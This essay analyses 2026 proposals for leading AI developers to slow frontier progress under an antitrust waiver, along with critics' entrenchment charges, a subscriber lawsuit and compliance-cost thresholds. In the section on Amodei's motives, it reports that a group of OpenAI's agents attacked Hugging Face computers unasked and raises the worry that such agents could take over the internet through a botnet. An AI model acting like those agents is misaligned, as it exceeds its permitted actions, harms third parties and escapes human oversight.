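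*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. This is convenient for officials, as working with trade associations was for the NRA. Developers outside the forum could learn of new expectations later than their competitors. Faisal's article is a secondhand account, so the arrangement needs better confirmation.

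No public body enforces the accord. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company's own board committee will judge whether the company has complied. The task force can call meetings and publicize promises, but the reported terms do not let it fine a company or stop a release.

The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The commission enforces competition law and investigated the steel code in 1934, so its chairman is well placed to notice if the standards shut out smaller developers. The task force has asked the President's science advisers to examine risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets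 to work*. Competition is not among these first subjects of study. The task force's 120-day period of work began on October 15 and should end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, involves more governments but also lacks enforcement. France and Canada signed, while the United States and China did not. The signers agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord, so the largest companies have thus far been free to choose which promises to make.

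## The 2026 proposal for AI companies to slow down together under an antitrust waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading AI developers improve their models less quickly. He asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss how. The companies that signed the White House accord 17 days later did not agree to slow down. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is much closer to a cartel than a promise to hire auditors is, and critics soon accused the companies of trying to protect themselves.

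### What Amodei wanted to slow

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer of 2026, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An incident had also alarmed him: a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was minor, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

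Under the "pacing" Amodei proposed, companies would keep training models, but each would take enough time to make its models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them.

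His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading developer | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's |
| Democratic coordination | Leading developers in democratic countries | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments | Seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it |

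Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings. They would check both Anthropic's training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public agency, while METR, his example of an evaluator, is a private organization.

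The second step needed the government's permission. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that officials mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. To enable them, officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," but would not have to take part.

Under the minimum version of Amodei's request, officials would give permission in advance and might learn what the companies had agreed to only if the companies or their evaluators published it. The NRA codes and Japan's recession cartels were supervised more closely, since officials had to approve their terms.

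It is also unclear how broad a waiver the companies wanted. A waiver for conversations would let them warn each other about a model's dangerous behavior or compare their tests, without restricting anyone. But Amodei's second step included limits on progress, which are agreements about how good each company's product may become. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The charge that a waiver would protect the leading companies is much stronger against a waiver that broad.

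### How the other companies answered

The heads of three competing companies publicly supported Amodei the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that his company had been discussing pacing for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." Huamani reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

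Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. This is convincing for anything a company can do by itself, such as admitting evaluators, but less so for a joint limit on progress, because antitrust law applies mainly to agreements between competitors.

The safety argument for acting together is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers without making anyone much safer, since its rivals will still release their models on schedule. An article in Lawfare, written before Amodei's essay, quotes one leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." If several companies feel this way, they could all keep racing even though each would prefer to slow down. The article argues that uncertainty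 about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that this problem is most acute for a joint pause.

Cartels also have trouble checking whether members keep their promises. In the pencil makers' draft code, price filing would have exposed anyone who cut prices. Embedded evaluators could similarly check whether each company was keeping its promise to slow down. These checks would make a safety pact more credible, but they would also help companies maintain a collusive one.

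Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He probably meant that no company would fall behind for being careful. But if every company slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead, and his critics focused on this.

### The charge that the leaders were protecting themselves

Three days after the essay, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. In his view, they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

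Ferguson's argument depends on combining regulations with an antitrust exemption. The exemption might let the established companies stop competing with each other and slow down, while the regulations might keep out newcomers who could otherwise take their customers. This is a sound account of how entrenchment could happen, and Japan's gasoline import law similarly kept cheap competition away from domestic refiners. However, in the remarks that Godoy reports, Ferguson did not identify a rule that a new AI company could not meet. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tried to design its proposals to slow the leading companies.

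In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging," according to Law360. A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors, so this was much the same accusation as Ferguson's. But Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

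Trump rejected the calls for regulation for nearly the opposite reason, asking why the industry's leaders wanted rules that, if strongly enforced, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Hviid and Olczak's work on fixed costs suggests one answer, since a company can profit from an expensive rule if the rule drives out a competitor. Amodei could also believe that the danger is real, but even a sincere proposal can keep competitors out.

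Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, ahead of OpenAI, had just had two straight profitable quarters, and was preparing to go public. The leading company has the most to gain from keeping the ranking as it is. But it may also be among the first to see what the newest models can do, so its lead is not good evidence of bad faith.

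In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse," but offered a way to structure safety talks until there was "real leadership" in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

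Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed letting the government absolve AI companies of responsibility for harm. His objection differs from that of these critics, though he is often grouped with them. On September 15 he told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate," according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports his view that absolving them would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people."

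An antitrust waiver would not directly shield AI companies from liability, which was Bessent's concern. The victims of a cyberattack could still sue the company whose model carried it out, even if that company had permission to discuss safety with its rivals. His objection would apply if the company could defend itself by showing that it had kept to an officially approved pace. That defense would favor companies in the pact, but Bessent's argument was about who pays for accidents and has little bearing on whether newcomers could compete.

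The European Union's antitrust chief disputed Amodei's starting point, arguing that competition reduces the risks of AI. This might be true partly because customers can leave a careless developer only if they have an alternative. Amodei relies on a similar effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he wrote that recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices and that other companies then became more interested in adopting them. If all the companies followed one agreed standard, they might have less reason to exceed it.

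### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after the essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had already made an illegal agreement to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers would get less for their money. They wanted to represent paying subscribers across the country.

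The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. This concession was sensible because the Supreme Court held in *Pennington* (1965) that competitors may lobby officials together even if they hope to eliminate a rival. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, instead attacked "private self-serving agreements" that would leave the companies in control of AI safety.

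To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Four executives praising the same idea on one day is some evidence of a common plan, but companies can support an idea in public without committing to it. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, which does not slow anything by itself. The subscribers will also have to show they were harmed, and six days was too short for a slowdown to affect any product.

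Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reported on October 3 that the court in *Buist v. Anthropic* had not yet certified a class, so the four plaintiffs represented only themselves. Their complaint is about harm to customers, so a win would not show that the companies had excluded smaller developers.

### Why most antitrust experts preferred guidance

The idea of an exemption predates Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in 2026. Defense bills are attractive for this purpose because Congress nearly always passes them. Further negotiations followed, and Gold's September headline uses only the word "sought", which suggests that the exemption may not have survived.

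In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue a similar advisory opinion.

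The experts gave several reasons. One thought that courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason," by which they weigh an agreement's good and bad effects on competition. That expert also warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that new technology would soon make an act of Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third thought the leading developers had shown they did not act on safety incentives, and wanted the government to regulate them directly.

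One respondent cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was too dangerous would be making a similar argument. The precedent therefore makes a joint limit on progress legally risky, even if there are good reasons for it.

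That risk is also the best argument against relying on guidance. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies what it plans to do, but the letter does not stop subscribers from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. Congress could block such lawsuits with an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts thought explicit coordination called for an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope."

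Guidance may well be enough for less ambitious cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination."

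An American waiver would also leave companies that sell their models in Europe open to investigation there. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual antitrust exemptions in 2004. It has since offered some protection to competitors who set common standards, but only for environmental sustainability.

### From a waiver to legislation

By November Amodei was emphasizing legislation more. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. If Congress set the pace, the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves, so they would need a waiver much less. But Ferguson's suspicion applied to regulations too, and the leading companies would presumably lobby over the details.

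In the same essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Any limit on progress, whether the companies or Congress set it, would need a common measure of ability. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that come next a geometric mean probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. If that probability rises to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5. Under a limit of 5, a developer could not go below that score on a specified set of text until it proved that its safeguards worked.

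Such a limit would be hard to enforce because developers near it would want a worse score, and making a model predict text badly is much easier than making it predict text well.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

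Publishing scores on a shared measure would carry less legal risk than agreeing on a limit, since each company can do it alone. But the scores would help competitors check that none of them was moving ahead.

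## Whether AI safety pacts would shut out new developers

A safety pact among AI companies could make every developer pay for tests and audits, require a license to train or release a model, or limit how capable any model may be. Tests and audits add a fixed cost, which a company rich enough to train a leading model can usually afford. A license requirement is more dangerous to newcomers because officials could refuse the license or take months to decide. A capability limit holds back the leaders first, so it could help newcomers catch up, unless only the leaders can afford the safeguards required to exceed it.

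### Who would write the rules

Under the American steel code, the largest producers could veto changes because votes depended on sales. AI companies have no such vote, but the six that signed the White House accord can write its standards without asking smaller developers. Small developers would get a hearing on new laws, but the leading companies take part in that process too, and OpenAI gave policymakers its own draft rules in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that the draft was far more detailed on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds or the bodies that would assess developers. Those missing details would matter most to a newcomer, and the institute expects policymakers to work out many of them.

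State legislators have mostly passed mild laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that bills in California and New York both included compulsory outside audits at some stage but lost them before becoming law. Illinois kept the requirement. Compulsory audits would have been an obvious way for the leading companies to raise their rivals' costs through state law, so their removal in California and New York is some evidence that the companies were not trying to do this.

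But CSIS also found that the bills that succeeded mirrored what the industry was already doing. Such a law requires little change from the leaders, while a newcomer has to build the same procedures from nothing. The leaders could therefore gain an advantage without lobbying for strict rules.

### What tests and audits would cost

Published estimates of compliance costs are rough, but most are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced a strict version of the European Union's rules, which the European Parliament had proposed. It sorted models by the number of operations, or basic calculations, that went into training them:

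| Training operations | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Compliance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁶ | About €2 billion | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The larger developer invests 33 times as much but pays less than twice as much for compliance. The Future Society, which wanted strict rules, may have underestimated the costs, since it assumed that five extra employees could do the internal testing in three to five months. If the true costs were ten times higher, compliance would add about 14 percent to the smaller developer's investment and 0.7 percent to the larger one's. That would seriously handicap the smaller developer, but the main American and European thresholds are all well above 10²⁴ operations.

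An opponent of regulation also arrived at modest figures. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how much work an early version of the state's RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. Asking language models is a weak way to estimate a law's cost, and the wide range suggests the estimates were guesses.

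*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates for the European rules, up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost. That figure comes from a 2021 study, done before anyone was spending billions on a single model.

Investigating an accident could cost a developer more than routine paperwork. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI could supply its own model for the work, but a small developer might have to buy access to a competitor's.

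The cost of computing is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million. The Future Society's figure is higher because it includes buying the chips outright. Compliance, at €1.4 million, is only 1 to 2 percent of even the lower figure. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion per model by 2027 if the trend continues.

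Eric Miller, a technology adviser writing in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), objects that Anthropic can afford complex compliance rules but "a ten-person start-up cannot." Few ten-person start-ups could afford a $100 million training run either, so the rules would rarely be what stopped them. This is an important difference from 1934, when Jacob Maged could compete with larger cleaners from a one-man shop. The rules are more likely to discourage a company with a few hundred employees and a billion dollars from investors. There are so few of these that losing even one could noticeably reduce competition.

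### Which developers the thresholds spare

A size threshold is a level of revenue, computing power or spending below which a rule does not apply. Current laws and bills set them at very different levels:

| Rule | Computing threshold | Company size for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
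| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations | No revenue test | In force, though older models have until August 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Proposed in July 2026 |
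| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Proposed in July 2026 |

The California figures come from Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), and the European figure comes from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). European officials can also designate smaller models they consider a systemic risk.

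New York originally planned to cover any company that spent more than $5 million on one advanced model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That would have included a start-up with a large computing bill and no customers. Legislators agreed to replace the spending test with a revenue test, which spares such a company the heavier duties, according to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

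A new developer would not escape the New York law completely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers of any size that pass 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report with each new model. The law does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) notes that start-ups dispute whether the revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs, but he doesn't say how large those costs are.

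Amodei points to thresholds like these to answer the charge that Anthropic is protecting itself. He said the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

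This is a fair description of how the rules treat most small AI companies, which never train a model near 10²⁶ operations. It is less convincing for a newcomer trying to overtake Anthropic, because such a company must train an advanced model and will eventually cross the thresholds.

Suppose a start-up spends a total of $1.05 billion on AI in its first three years and has revenue of $85 million over the same period. It would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if its model passed the computing threshold. Once the Act was fully in effect, the start-up would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor.

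If this cost $5 million a year, it would amount to 1 percent of the start-up's latest AI spending and 8 percent of its revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue in August 2026 was running at $65 billion a year, it would be less than 0.01 percent of revenue. The start-up is at a disadvantage, but a company that can raise $500 million in a year could probably raise another $5 million. It would also know months in advance that it was approaching the threshold. It would still be far below the "very large" tier, where a government-licensed verifier would have to assess a company's safety at least every six months.

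Size exemptions can also discourage growth, but less so in an industry growing this fast. At a 10 percent profit margin, a company would need about $50 million in extra sales to cover the $5 million. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026. At that rate, a company with $500 million in revenue would add another $50 million in about two weeks.

Amodei's claim is roughly right about cost, at least for audits and reports, but that doesn't mean it holds for a rule that lets officials stop a model.

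### Permission to train or release a model

Oklahoma's old license for ice makers let the state turn away a newcomer because existing plants were meeting demand. A license based on safety has a better test, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how many competitors it has, so in principle any number of developers could pass.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that outside experts test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's release. He also called for protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A similar bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according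 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Even a fair test takes time, and the delay is hardest on a company with only one product. If a start-up spends $1 million a day and can't sell anything until officials approve its first model, a 90-day review costs it $90 million. An established company may also know the reviewers from earlier applications. Trump's adviser David Sacks has warned of "long queues" under such a system, and his warning is more persuasive than the argument about paperwork.

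A license to train would be more restrictive than a license to release. A company that has finished a model can demonstrate it to investors and show reviewers how it behaves. One that needs permission to start training can offer only a plan, and officials may put more trust in a plan from a company with a track record.

Safety pacts would pose a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied its files, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. A cautious official would therefore have good reason to approve a closed model and refuse an equally capable open one. This policy might be right on safety grounds and still remove one of the main sources of competition.

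The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be milder. It would prohibit a large developer from developing or operating an advanced model until it had filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. However, the statement covers only basic facts such as addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill states no ground for rejecting a complete one. The fees have to cover the cost of running the register, but the bill doesn't explain how to divide them among companies, and an equal fee would burden the smallest ones most.

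The bill would stop models mainly through emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. The federal government could restrict a model on those grounds only through these orders, so developers would have more protection than Anthropic had when officials used export controls against it in June 2026.

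### A limit that holds back the leaders first

A limit on AI capability resembles a production quota, but it would be easier on new developers. Quotas based on past output, like those in the lumber code, hold back growing firms. A capability limit would be the same for every developer, and the leaders would reach it first.

In a hypothetical example, a leading developer's best model scores 100 on an agreed test and a newcomer's scores 70. Each company gains 20 points a year. A pact sets a limit of 110. The leader reaches it after six months and has to stop, while the newcomer keeps improving and catches up after two years.

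Now suppose a developer may pass the limit once it has safeguards that cost $2 billion. The leader finishes building them at the end of the second year and starts improving again. The newcomer can't afford them and stays at 110. The table gives the leader's advantage in points:

| Time | No limit | Limit that nobody may pass | Limit that only the leader can afford to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
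| After 1 year | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| After 2 years | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 years | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| After 4 years | 30 | 0 | 40 |

With the expensive safeguards, the newcomer catches up and then falls further behind than it would have without a pact. The outcome depends on how long the safeguards take to become affordable after the leader moves on. If they took less than a year, the newcomer would end up 20 points behind instead of the original 30. If they took more than 18 months, it would be worse off. A pact could shorten the wait by requiring any company that passes the limit to publish its safety methods or share them cheaply.

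A limit would also make entry cheaper. If training the most advanced model costs $1 billion today and the cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year, a newcomer will need about $12 billion to match the leaders in two years. But *Sovereign by necessity?* also observes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap to reach. If a limit held the leaders at a fixed level, the cost of matching them would fall each year.

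The example leaves out some of the leader's advantages. Newcomers learn partly from the leaders' models, so their progress might slow when the leaders stop. The leader could also use the pause to cut prices and sign long contracts. Investors who back a newcomer in the hope that it will overtake everyone might not fund one that can only catch up.

### Developers outside a pact

If the leading companies agreed to slow down voluntarily, anyone outside the agreement could continue at full speed. Outsiders would gain, like a Japanese manufacturer that ignored a recession cartel, and the members would soon want a law that bound everyone. That law would be a greater threat to newcomers than the original agreement.

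A law could reach some foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act would cover companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and New York's law applies to developers who make their models available in the state. But Sacks argues that China would not adopt the same constraints, and Americans could still download Chinese open-weight models. The leading American developers would therefore have trouble using a pact to keep prices high unless the government also restricted foreign models. Such restrictions could have a security purpose, but they would also protect those developers, much as Japan's gasoline import law protected refiners.

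The leading companies also disagree about how much to restrict. On July 24, 2026, a group of 25 companies and organizations defended open-weight models in an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as well as smaller developers such as Mistral and Arcee AI. They argued that open models let start-ups build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition." They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and helps newcomers learn from the leaders.

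According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter eventually had 235 signers, including Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a position in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation." Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's investment from copying and also make it harder for followers to catch up.

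The signers also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit when more companies train and run models. The letter is therefore poor evidence that open models are safe, though it is good evidence that the largest firms do not all want the same rules. A cartel that excluded open-weight developers would face powerful opponents, as the druggists faced Macy's and the other department stores.

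Companies that disagree about open weights could still agree on a capability limit. Four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

### Safeguards for newcomers

Publishing the rules is the easiest protection to provide, and officials could do it without revealing the most sensitive test questions. The FRONTIER Act would require its regulations to go through the usual federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and the public can comment. Like the NRA's hearings, public comments help only if officials have the time and expertise to act on them.

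Reserving seats for small developers would be harder to get right. The film code reserved seats for independents, but the Darrow Board found that few of the people who held them were really independent. A small AI developer that rents its computers from Microsoft or Google might likewise be reluctant to vote against its supplier. Small developers should therefore choose their own representatives, and larger companies should not be able to remove them. This would still leave companies that do not exist yet without representation.

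Independent review needs auditors whom the leading companies don't control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts with deep, secure access to a developer's private information. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and large developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar developers from making payment depend on the result. Government auditors would also report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were independent of the industry. These measures all concern the quality of the safety checks. Someone would also have to track the kind of figures the Darrow Board never had: how many developers had entered or left, how long each had waited for approval, and what compliance had cost companies of different sizes.

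Larger companies could pay more of the cost of testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared testing fund. A company that invested $100 billion would pay $50 million, and one that invested $200 million would pay $100,000. This would remove most of the disadvantage that a fixed cost creates for smaller companies, though the fund would need managers who did not favor its largest contributors.

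Expiry dates are most useful for licenses and capability limits, which can do the most damage if they outlast the danger. Frazier recommends them for AI laws generally, so that legislators have to check whether a law is working. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire, but the bill's summary gives no end date for its other duties. Officials would review the size thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. This would protect small developers from a gradual tightening of the rules, but the rules would not cover smaller models that became dangerous.

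An expiry date is a weak safeguard if renewal is easy, as it seems to have been for Japan's scrap cartel. A capability limit should therefore expire unless officials publish new evidence that the danger remains and that newcomers can realistically meet the conditions for exceeding the limit.
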